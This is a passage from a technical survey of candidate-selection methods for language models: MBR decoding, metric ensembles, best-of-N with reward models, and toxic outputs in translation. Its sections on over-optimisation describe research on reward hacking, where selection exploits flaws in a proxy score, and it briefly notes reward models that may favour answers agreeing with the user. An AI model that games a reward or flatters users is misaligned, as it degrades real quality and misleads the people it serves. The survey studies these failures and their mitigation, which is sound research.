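| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The gains tend to shrink as the models get stronger, which fits the explanation by Kovacs and colleagues. But Tan and colleagues compared the selected translation with a single random sample, while Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding. Random samples are often worse than greedy translations, so part of the improvement in the table, and perhaps most of it for the two largest models, may only make up for the randomness. The averages are also uncertain because they cover only 50 segments, which may be why the 7-billion-parameter model scored below the 3-billion one on single samples.

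Averaged over six language pairs, BLEU and chrF++ stopped improving at 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly, while the neural metrics continued to rise. The annotators rated only the two extremes, a single sample and the best of 1,024, so we don't know whether people would have seen any difference between the best of 32 and the best of 1,024.

### Combining several metrics

Kovacs and colleagues give an example in which a seller's reply is translated, and a fluent version that wrongly says the item is out of stock scores higher on two metrics. This version fits the situation, so a metric that responds mainly to fluency and general topic is unlikely to penalize it. For the customer, it is much worse than an awkward sentence with the right information.

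Kovacs and colleagues try to prevent such choices with ensembles. Each metric ranks all the candidates, and the program outputs the candidate with the best average rank. Ranks are easier to combine than scores, because the metrics use different scales and MetricX counts downwards. Suppose four metrics rank a larger pool that includes these three versions of the reply:

| Candidate | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C | Metric D | Average rank |
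|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, but "out of stock" | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 3.25 |
| Correct, slightly stiff | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Correct, awkward | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.75 |

Decoding with either metric A or metric B alone would output the wrong information. The ensemble outputs the slightly stiff but correct version because C and D penalize the error. In the human evaluation, ensembles of utility functions did better than a single function.

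How much an ensemble helps depends on how similar the metrics' errors are. If $K$ metrics have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average score has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}.$$

If ten metrics have unrelated errors, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of their average has a standard deviation of $0.32\sigma$. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the figure is $0.88\sigma$, so adding nine metrics to the first removes only 12% of the error. Pombal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between the sentence scores of COMET and BLEURT. Part of that comes from agreement about quality, so the correlation between their errors could be different. But neural metrics are often trained on the same human ratings and use similar architectures, so their errors are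 unlikely to be independent.

Averaging ranks also discards information about how bad a candidate is. Suppose nine of ten metrics rank a faulty translation first among 128 candidates, and the tenth detects the fault and ranks it last. Its average rank of 13.7 still beats that of a sound translation that all ten rank fifteenth. For errors that only one metric can detect, it would be safer to reject candidates outright based on that metric alone.

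Kovacs and colleagues also tested a two-step method that uses quality-estimation metrics to discard the weaker candidates, then MBR decoding to choose among the rest. MBR decoding with 128 candidates takes 16,384 comparisons per metric. Filtering them down to 32 first reduces this to 1,024, plus 128 ratings for the filter. The filter compares each candidate with the source, while MBR decoding compares it with other candidates. A toxicity classifier could also serve as the filter.

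The filter can also change the consensus if the surviving candidates serve as the pseudo-references. Suppose 30 of 128 samples contain the false statement "out of stock", and 20 of them make the best 32 partly because they are fluent. The statement's share rises from 23% of the samples to 63% of the pseudo-references, so MBR decoding will tend to favour it. Using all the samples as pseudo-references would avoid this, but would require 4,096 comparisons instead of 1,024.

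### An error that all the metrics share

An ensemble can't detect an error that none of its members detects. Tan and colleagues found one when translating English into Icelandic, a language in which the smaller Qwen2.5 models are weak. For a source sentence about prison oversight, a single sample was garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30 on CometKiwi. The best of 256 samples mixed garbled Icelandic with Chinese and scored 0.41. The best of 1,024 was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80.

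For every model except the largest, BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply as the number of candidates grew. The neural metrics all rose, including those that compare the output with an Icelandic reference translation. An ensemble of the neural metrics would presumably have given high scores to the Chinese text as well. Adding chrF++ to the ensemble would help only if the neural metrics didn't outweigh it. The result resembles the earlier calculation with a rare defective text.

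MBR decoding with an overlap score might have avoided this choice, because a Chinese text overlaps very little with garbled Icelandic ones. It might still not have produced a good translation, since the pool may not have contained one. A program that identifies each candidate's language could at least detect the failure and leave the sentence untranslated.

### Training towards the score

Developers can avoid the cost of sampling many candidates by training a model to produce high-scoring texts directly. One way is to fine-tune it on texts that a decoder selected. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the score serves as the reward. Ichihara and colleagues compared the two in their work on consensus training, in which a text's reward $R_i$ is its average BLEURT score against the group of samples drawn for the same prompt. The method converts the reward into an advantage:

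$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}.$$

Training makes texts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less so. An error that raises all the rewards equally cancels out, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify an error that favours some texts. If four texts have rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82, the last has an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would have if the rewards were 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.80. When the texts are almost equally good, a slight bias in the utility function can therefore affect training as much as a large difference in quality would. Ichihara and colleagues also tested a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

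These were the average COMET scores for translation from English into three languages, with two base models:

| Method | COMET |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.616 |
| Reinforcement learning with random rewards | 0.638 |
| Fine-tuning on MBR-selected texts | 0.672 |
| MBR decoding, no training | 0.711 |
| Consensus training | 0.719 |
| Consensus training without division | 0.748 |

Random rewards raised the score by 0.022, so not all of the improvement comes from the utility function. COMET is also not an independent check on training with BLEURT, because the two metrics are closely related. The results on the Japanese test of social bias are more convincing, because its questions have correct answers. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 34.4% for one model and from 42.6% to 49.0% for the other. Ichihara and colleagues warn that a model may learn the shortcomings of an imperfect utility function,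 and they leave human evaluation to future work.

Tan and colleagues reproduced a method that trains Qwen2.5 with a large version of CometKiwi as the reward, and their English–Chinese results suggest how far such training can move a model. The trained model with 7 billion parameters scored higher than the ordinary one on xCOMET (78.0 against 73.6) but much lower on BLEU (27.8 against 35.2). Reranking eight samples from the ordinary model with a smaller CometKiwi achieved most of the xCOMET gain, reaching 77.0, and raised BLEU slightly to 35.8. The trained model with 3 billion parameters was worse than the ordinary one on all five metrics. Including BLEU in the reward kept BLEU high but made it an interfering metric too. Nobody rated these translations, so the lower BLEU could reflect worse translations or just different wording.

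Training towards a learned score can produce real improvements. Direct Quality Optimization, described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, uses a quality-estimation model in place of human preferences. Its developers report that human evaluation confirmed the gains. Training on only some of a multilingual model's languages improved the others too.

Filtering the training data seems to cause milder interference. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of Gemma, a small Google model, on 80,000 English–Chinese examples from a pool of 10 million. Choosing the examples with CometKiwi instead of at random raised COMET from 76.8 to 79.3 and BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2. Overlap scores and neural metrics both rose, so the improvement is probably real. But on CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, the top score went to the model whose training data had been filtered with that same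 metric, so these scores can't show which filter was best.

Ichihara and colleagues found that the scores of a model's outputs varied less as consensus training progressed. If the outputs also become more alike, a decoder with a different utility function has fewer distinct outputs to choose from. MBR decoding draws its pseudo-references from the same model, so they would also be biased towards whatever the training had rewarded.

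## What changes when the score is a reward model?

Developers often use best-of-N to select a chatbot's answers, with a reward model as the score. They usually assume that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

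A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers $a$. Training adjusts the reward model until its score differences fit the human choices in the training data as well as possible.

Best-of-N uses no pseudo-references, so an answer's score doesn't depend on the other samples. Suppose we ask a chatbot a factual question and draw 100 answers, of which 80 repeat a popular misconception, 19 are correct and one is confident nonsense. MBR decoding will probably choose the misconception, because most of the other answers are similar to it. Best-of-N will choose a correct answer if the reward model scores it highest, however rare it is. But it will choose the nonsense if the reward model scores that highest, whereas MBR decoding would almost certainly reject an answer so unlike the others.

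MBR decoding protects against faults that are rare among the samples, but not against common ones. Best-of-N can reject both kinds, but only if the reward model gives low enough scores to outputs that contain them.

### Measuring over-optimisation

With an imperfect reward model, drawing more candidates may raise the reward while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Measuring it with human raters would take a very large number of ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by letting a large reward model stand in for people:

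1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters compared pairs of answers from a GPT-3 model and marked the one it scored higher. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
2. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons.
3. They selected answers by best-of-N with a proxy and scored the winners with the gold model.

They plotted the gold score against the distance between the selected answers and the model's ordinary answers. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-N depends only on $N$. To see why, rank all possible answers by reward and let $u$ be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of $N$ has density $N u^{N-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as $N$ grows. If there are no ties, the divergence is

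$$K = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{K}$, this curve fitted the gold scores well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain over a random answer, in standard deviations of the gold score. The gain rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and then falls. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. To show the shape, the last column of this table uses invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$:

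| Candidates | $K$ | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the gain peaks at about 147 candidates and would disappear only at about 24 million. It falls slowly because $K$ grows with the logarithm of $N$.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it held up when they tested it with 60,000. That is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Larger proxies and more training comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size did little better than chance.

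They also tried a larger chatbot, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. It gained less from selection, which fits Kovacs and colleagues' explanation that a stronger model leaves less to gain. But its gold score peaked at almost the same $K$, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. So a better chatbot didn't make the reward model's errors less harmful.

Gao and colleagues prove that independent, normally distributed errors, like those in the earlier calculation of the optimizer's curse, can't cause this fall. They conclude that the errors must have some other form. For example, a few answers might get very high scores that they don't deserve.

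The gold model is only a substitute for people, so the experiment can't detect errors that the gold model and the proxies share. If both overrated long answers, for example, the gold score would count the extra length as an improvement.

### How much does more preference data help?

The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clear rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any number of candidates.

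This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, so more data helps, but each further improvement takes far more of it. The exact form is less certain, because $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy and slightly better when the training labels contained noise.

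Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where the true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{Gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The constant $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the term with $M$, the limit stops rising, because the comparisons contain too little information to identify better answers. For best-of-N, $K$ is roughly $\log N$, so there is little point in increasing the number of candidates faster than the number of comparisons. The formula predicts only that the gain levels off, and whether it then falls depends on which answers the reward model overrates.

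### Why a larger pool exposes larger errors

A reward model can be accurate on average and badly wrong about the answers that best-of-N selects. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) analyses how much these errors can lower the true reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the chatbot's ordinary answers. Best-of-N can select an answer only if it is among the $N$ draws, so any particular answer is at most $N$ times as likely to be the output as it would be with a single draw. The mean squared error among selected answers is therefore at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and the root-mean-square error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$.

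If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 with 25 candidates. With 2,500 candidates it is 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues combine it with the benefit of a larger pool. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the loss compared with a good target policy is at most about

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

where $C$ is larger if the chatbot rarely produces answers as good as the target's. The first term shrinks as the program draws more answers, and the second grows. They also constructed cases in which the loss really does grow roughly as $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, so a cleverer proof couldn't remove that term.

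Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, doesn't always take the highest score. The program goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The method computes the threshold $\lambda$ from the sampled scores, and a larger $\beta$ makes the selection more cautious. An answer with an extremely high score is more likely to be accepted than others, but it isn't selected automatically. For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee on quality doesn't weaken as $N$ grows.

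Huang and colleagues tested both methods on questions with known answers, so they didn't need a gold reward model. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains harder ones, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with unselected answers from the same model, Phi-3-Mini. Best-of-N used 8,192 candidates.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
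|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N was less accurate on GSM8K than picking an answer at random. With the two strongest, it improved accuracy considerably on every task, even at 8,192 candidates. Over-optimisation is therefore not a reason to avoid best-of-N altogether. Pessimism had the higher average in most cases, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because $\beta$ was set to its best value but $N$ wasn't tuned for best-of-N.

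*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K with ordinary best-of-N. Its cautious variant kept improving as the number of candidates grew.

### Finding the point where answers start to get worse

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, asked what shapes the quality curve can take. If $r_t(u)$ is the true reward of an answer at position $u$ in the reward model's ranking, the expected true reward of the best of $N$ is

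$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r_t(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

They prove that this curve turns at most once, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold.

A small region of bad scores can lower the threshold to a few candidates. Suppose the true reward equals $u$ for the bottom 95% of answers but drops steadily from 0.95 to 0 in the top 5%. A random answer has an expected true reward of about 0.48. Choosing the highest-scoring of 6 answers raises this to 0.72, the peak, but choosing from 50 gives only 0.34. A pool of 6 has a 26% chance of including at least one answer from the faulty region, and a pool of 50 has a 92% chance.

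Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test on 60,000 sampled answers to one summarisation prompt. They changed the reward so that, among the top-ranked answers, a higher score meant a worse answer. They then compared best-of-N with soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's score. A small $\lambda$ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a very large one makes it the same as best-of-N. When the reversed scoring affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once there were about 50 or more candidates.

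They also trained small proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold reward model, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell as $N$ grew. In others it fell from the start, so the best choice was not to use the reward model.

Their program, HedgeTune, estimates the best $N$ or $\lambda$ from a calibration set of answers with both proxy and true scores. Developers must get the true scores from people or from a better but more expensive model. The estimate is also an average over prompts, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know where over-optimisation begins for a particular prompt.

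### Biases that selection could pass on

A reward model learns from the choices of particular people on particular texts, so it may work less well for other users. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing reward-model scores on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, using both machine-translated and human-written examples. The models were 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences on the African American Language texts, and they often scored these texts lower than the White Mainstream English versions.

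These measurements are of scores on paired texts, so the effect on selected answers is an inference. If the candidates differ in dialect, selection would probably tend to favour White Mainstream English, just as a metric that scores masculine forms higher can reduce the share of feminine translations.

The lower accuracy would also reduce the benefit of selection. Suppose reward and quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. The reward model then orders a random pair correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, and the candidate it scores highest out of 100 has an expected gain of $2.51\rho$ standard deviations of quality. If accuracy fell from 75% to 71%, the expected gain would fall from 1.77 to 1.54, so speakers of the dialect would get about 13% less improvement even if all the candidates were in the same dialect.

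Any other feature that a reward model overrates could become more common in the output in the same way. If the people who compared the answers tended to pick longer ones, or ones that agreed with the user, the reward model could learn to score such answers higher. It could also learn to score answers lower for mentioning a religion or an ethnic group. As with gender, paired texts can reveal such a bias, but only a comparison with random picks from the same pool shows its effect on the output.

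Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) made this kind of comparison for unsafe answers in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They sampled 256 answers from a Qwen model for each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. A safety classifier removed the answers it labeled unsafe, and a reward model chose among the rest. A different classifier then checked the selected answers.

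With a single candidate, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 candidates, this rose to 13.4% when the reward model was Beaver and fell to 6.8% when it was Skywork. Both reward models ranked the same candidates, and the filter's decisions were the same, so the difference must come from the rankings.

Wachi and colleagues also separated two ways in which an unsafe answer could be selected. In 1.6% of cases, the filter had left only unsafe answers, so no ranking could have helped. In others, an unsafe answer scored higher than an available safe one, which happened 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. Selecting with Beaver therefore made the answers less safe than a random choice, while selecting with Skywork made them safer but never eliminated unsafe answers. A classifier rather than people labeled the answers, so the exact rates also depend on its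 accuracy.

### Adding consensus to the reward

If best-of-N goes wrong by selecting unusual answers with inflated rewards, MBR decoding's preference for typical answers could help. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) combined the two in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*. Their method, MBR-BoN, outputs the answer with the highest sum of the reward and a weighted consensus score:

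$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{H}} \left[ r(x, y) + \beta\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y, y_j) \right]$$

The utility $u$ measures how similar two answers are in meaning, using vectors from a sentence-embedding model. The method is ordinary best-of-N when $\beta = 0$ and MBR decoding when $\beta$ is very large.

Suppose a typical answer has a reward of 0.70 and an average similarity of 0.80 to the other samples. An odd answer has a reward of 0.85 but an average similarity of only 0.40. Best-of-N chooses the odd answer because its reward is higher. If we add similarity to the reward with a weight of $\beta = 0.5$, the typical answer scores 1.10 and the odd one 1.05, so the typical answer is chosen.

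The added term penalises answers far from the centre of the samples. Jinnai and colleagues checked this by sampling 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and locating each answer along the main directions in which the answers varied. When they used ten directions, the correlation between an answer's consensus score and its distance from the centre was −0.85.

They prefer this measure to KL divergence because it accounts for meaning. "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" are unrelated outcomes under KL divergence, but their sentence vectors are very similar. In their tests, penalising KL divergence instead usually brought no improvement over plain best-of-N.

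### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

Jinnai and colleagues tested MBR-BoN on 805 general instructions from AlpacaFarm and on two sets of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Two language models each generated up to 128 answers per prompt. Three fairly weak proxy reward models were used to select among them, and a stronger reward model, Eurus, scored the selected answers. On AlpacaFarm, the proxies' rankings correlated with Eurus's at only 0.32 to 0.40.

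MBR-BoN scored higher on Eurus than both best-of-N and MBR decoding in most settings, though its proxy scores were lower than those of best-of-N. We would expect this if the added term prevented the selection of overrated answers. Jinnai and colleagues also trained a chatbot on preference pairs in which either MBR-BoN or best-of-N had selected the preferred answer. The chatbot did better when MBR-BoN had made the selections.

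For each combination of dataset and proxy, they chose the $\beta$ that gave the highest Eurus score on separate development prompts:

| Dataset | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | OASST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Helpfulness | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Harmlessness | 2 | 2 | 20 |

Values in different columns aren't directly comparable, because the reward models use different scales. But within each of the two SHP columns, the best weight on consensus was 20 to 40 times as large for harmlessness as for helpfulness. This suggests that the SHP models were less reliable for harmlessness than for helpfulness, so it was better to rely more on what the language model usually wrote. For OASST, the best value was always 20, the largest tested, so an even larger weight might have done better.

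The harmlessness results don't show how often the selected answers were actually harmful, because Eurus both determined the weight and judged the answers, and no people rated them. A developer would also need some reliable scores to choose $\beta$, although about ten development prompts were enough to find a nearly optimal value.

### When the samples share the fault

The consensus term rewards answers that are typical of the language model, whether or not they are good. If every sample contains the same insult, no value of $\beta$ can remove it. If most but not all samples contain it, the term can do harm by favoring the samples with the insult over those without it.

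Suppose 80 of 100 answers contain an insult and 20 don't. Suppose also that the average similarity is 0.80 between two answers of the same kind and 0.70 between two of different kinds. The consensus score is then 0.78 for an answer with the insult and 0.72 for one without it. If the reward model scores the best polite answer 0.02 higher than the best insulting one, best-of-N chooses the polite answer. MBR-BoN chooses the insulting one when $\beta$ exceeds about 0.33, which includes the weight of 0.5 at which it rejected the odd answer earlier.

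The same limit applies to other methods that stay close to the model's usual answers. Wachi and colleagues tested a cautious method, similar to inference-time pessimism, on the answers that passed their safety filter. With Beaver, it kept the rate of unsafe answers closer to that of random selection. With Skywork, 8.7% of its selected answers were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N. Staying close to the pool protected against Beaver, which favoured unsafe answers, but lost some of the benefit of Skywork, which favoured safe ones.

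## When is a toxic candidate chosen?

MBR decoding can output only texts that the model has sampled, and some samples contain insults, threats or obscenities. In the ethics statement of *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues (2024) warn that the decoder may select toxic text if the translation system generates it. In the paper on the MBRS library, Deguchi and colleagues add that whether the decoder selects such text depends on the utility function. Neither paper measures how often this happens, and no published experiment seems to have done so.

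Expected-utility decoding chooses toxic text only if at least one candidate is toxic and that candidate gets the highest score. This can happen because the utility function hardly penalises the offensive words, or because enough of the other samples resemble the toxic text. Researchers have measured parts of this, mostly in machine translation.

### How often do the samples contain toxic text?

If 2% of a model's samples are toxic, a set of 100 independent samples contains at least one toxic text with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%.

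In translation, the main concern is added toxicity, meaning toxic content that has no counterpart in the source. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, measured it with HolisticBias, a set of about 473,000 English sentences such as "I am a disabled parent". The sentences combine templates and nouns with nearly 600 words that describe people. The researchers translated them into 164 languages with Meta's translation model NLLB and counted the translations that contained an entry from a list of toxic words in the target language. The same method found no toxic words in the English originals.

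Between 0 and 5% of the translations contained added toxicity, depending on the language, and the rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The 5% maximum is partly a cut-off, because the researchers excluded languages with higher rates on the grounds that the word lists were faulty. Native speakers checked the flagged sentences in several languages. Almost all the flags were correct in Catalan, French, Spanish and Basque, but 36% were false alarms in Western Persian and 59% in Simplified Chinese.

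Many of these errors turn a neutral but uncommon word into an insult. NLLB translated "gangly" into Catalan as a word meaning "bastard". SeamlessM4T, another Meta system, translated "stocky" into Spanish and "yuppie" into Italian as words meaning "stupid" (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023, *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*).

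General test sentences trigger much less added toxicity. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) reports an average of 0.15% on a set called Fleurs. *Omnilingual MT* reports rates for 207 languages on BOUQuET, a set of professionally written sentences that aren't toxic:

| System | Flagged, into English | Flagged, from English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (3B) | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| OMT-NLLB | 0.69% | 0.04% |
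| OMT-LLaMA | 0.52% | 0.06% |

The developers of these last two systems acknowledge that BOUQuET may not be good at triggering added toxicity. They suggest a more suitable dataset, such as the multilingual version of HolisticBias from *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2024), which triggered added toxicity at rates of up to 2.3%.

All these studies counted toxic translations among a system's ordinary outputs, with one output per sentence. Random samples probably contain more errors of every kind, so the rate of toxic translations in a candidate set could be higher.

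In chatbots and other open-ended generation, the rate of toxic output depends heavily on the prompt. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave seven open models prompts from an earlier collection, some of them toxic, and scored the continuations with Google's Perspective API. For Llama 3.1 8B, the "toxicity probability" was 20% after non-toxic prompts and 99% after toxic ones. For the version trained to follow instructions, it was 3% and 63%. This measure may be the share of prompts that produced a toxic continuation. It can't be an average toxicity score, as they describe it, because several of the figures are higher than the maximum scores they report for the same model.

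In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) stress-tested four small instruction-following models with prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate speech. Between 34 and 40% of the answers were toxic. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a toxicity rate of 4.2% for GPT-2, which had no safety training. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports that most language models have low toxicity scores, with high ones only in extreme cases. But even a safety-trained model can evidently fill much of the candidate set with toxic text if the prompt encourages it.

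### When toxic samples support each other

The effect of toxic samples on MBR decoding depends heavily on how they are spread over the inputs, which an average rate doesn't show. Suppose we draw 100 samples for each of 1,000 sentences, and 2% of all the samples are toxic. If every sentence has the same rate, 87% of the sets contain at least one toxic text, but the average set contains only two. If instead 20 of the sentences produce nothing but toxic samples, only 2% of the sets contain any, but the decoder has to choose a toxic text from each of those sets.

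Most real cases will fall in between, so we need to know how large a share of toxic samples is enough to win. Suppose two toxic samples have a utility of 0.95 against each other, two clean samples have 0.70, and a toxic and a clean sample have 0.60. The toxic samples might repeat the same insult in nearly the same sentence, for example, while the clean ones vary more. If the toxic share of the samples is $t$, the average utilities are

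$$\text{toxic: } 0.95t + 0.60(1-t) = 0.60 + 0.35t$$

$$\text{clean: } 0.70(1-t) + 0.60t = 0.70 - 0.10t$$

| Toxic share | Toxic candidate | Clean candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.604 | 0.699 |
| 10% | 0.635 | 0.690 |
| 20% | 0.670 | 0.680 |
| 23% | 0.681 | 0.677 |
| 30% | 0.705 | 0.670 |

A toxic candidate wins once the toxic share of the samples exceeds $0.10/0.45$, or about 22%. The utilities are invented, so the 22% is only an illustration. But it shows that toxic texts, like copies of the source, can win as a minority, even if the utility function doesn't favour toxicity.

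In general, let $T$ be the utility between two toxic samples, $C$ between two clean ones and $X$ between one of each. If $T$ and $C$ are both larger than $X$, toxic samples win when

$$t > \frac{C - X}{(C - X) + (T - X)}.$$

The result changes if the toxic samples are toxic in different ways. Suppose they have a utility of only 0.60 against each other too. Each toxic sample then averages about 0.60, however many there are. A clean sample still averages 0.61 when 90 of the 100 samples are toxic, so the decoder chooses a clean one. Jinnai and colleagues describe MBR decoding as choosing the medoid, the sample closest on average to all the others. A toxic text that resembles no other sample is far from the medoid. The same effect suppresses hallucinations and occasional copies of the source.

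The 22% figure also assumes that all clean candidates are equally good, but a toxic candidate has to beat the best one. If the averages of the clean candidates vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of about 70 will be about 0.05 above the mean. Toxic samples would then have to make up about a third of the set for a toxic candidate to be chosen.

The choice also depends on how the decoder weights the samples. Deguchi and colleagues note in the centroid paper that ordinary MBR decoding counts every sample equally, which can bias the choice when the candidates fall into separate groups. Their method clusters similar pseudo-references and compares each candidate with the cluster centres, which all count equally. If 30 nearly identical toxic samples out of 100 formed one of eight clusters, their weight would fall from 30% to 12.5%, and in the example a clean candidate would win.

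However, a single odd toxic sample could end up in its own cluster, which would raise its weight from 1% to 12.5%. Clustering therefore reduces the influence of large toxic groups but also weakens some of the protection against outliers. Deguchi and colleagues found that clustering raised COMET scores by up to 0.5 points when the candidates came from several translation systems, but they also used COMET to select the translations, and they didn't study toxic text.

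### Do toxic mistranslations recur?

The results from HolisticBias suggest that some descriptions of people lead to toxic translations more often than others. The rate was 3.0% for made-up descriptions and 1.5% for words about sexual orientation, compared with 0.4% for words about ability. In 76% of the toxic translations, the toxic word was the translation of the word describing the person, so a few difficult words can account for much of the problem.

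The word "queer" is a particularly clear case. It had 374 toxic mistranslations in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French, 201 in Basque and 24 in Catalan. Each description appears in about 780 sentences on average, so these are roughly 48%, 28%, 26% and 3% of the sentences. We can't compare these rates directly with the 22%, because they come from single translations of many different sentences, not many samples for one sentence. But if a model's preferred translation is toxic in a quarter or half of the sentences with a certain word, toxic versions probably make up a substantial share of the samples for many of those sentences.

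Costa-jussà and colleagues also tried to separate mistranslations from hallucinations, in which the toxic word corresponds to nothing in the source. This distinction helps predict what MBR decoding would do, because the same mistranslation can easily recur across samples, while hallucinations tend to differ. They estimated how much each output word depended on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far. If the source contributed less than 40%, they considered the word more likely to be a hallucination. Of the toxic words that corresponded to a description, 45.6% were above this threshold, which suggests mistranslation.

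The evidence for hallucination in the rest is weak. Only 54.8% of the *non-toxic* words were above the threshold, so nearly half of them would also count as likely hallucinations. We can conclude little more than that toxic words depended on the source slightly less than other words did.

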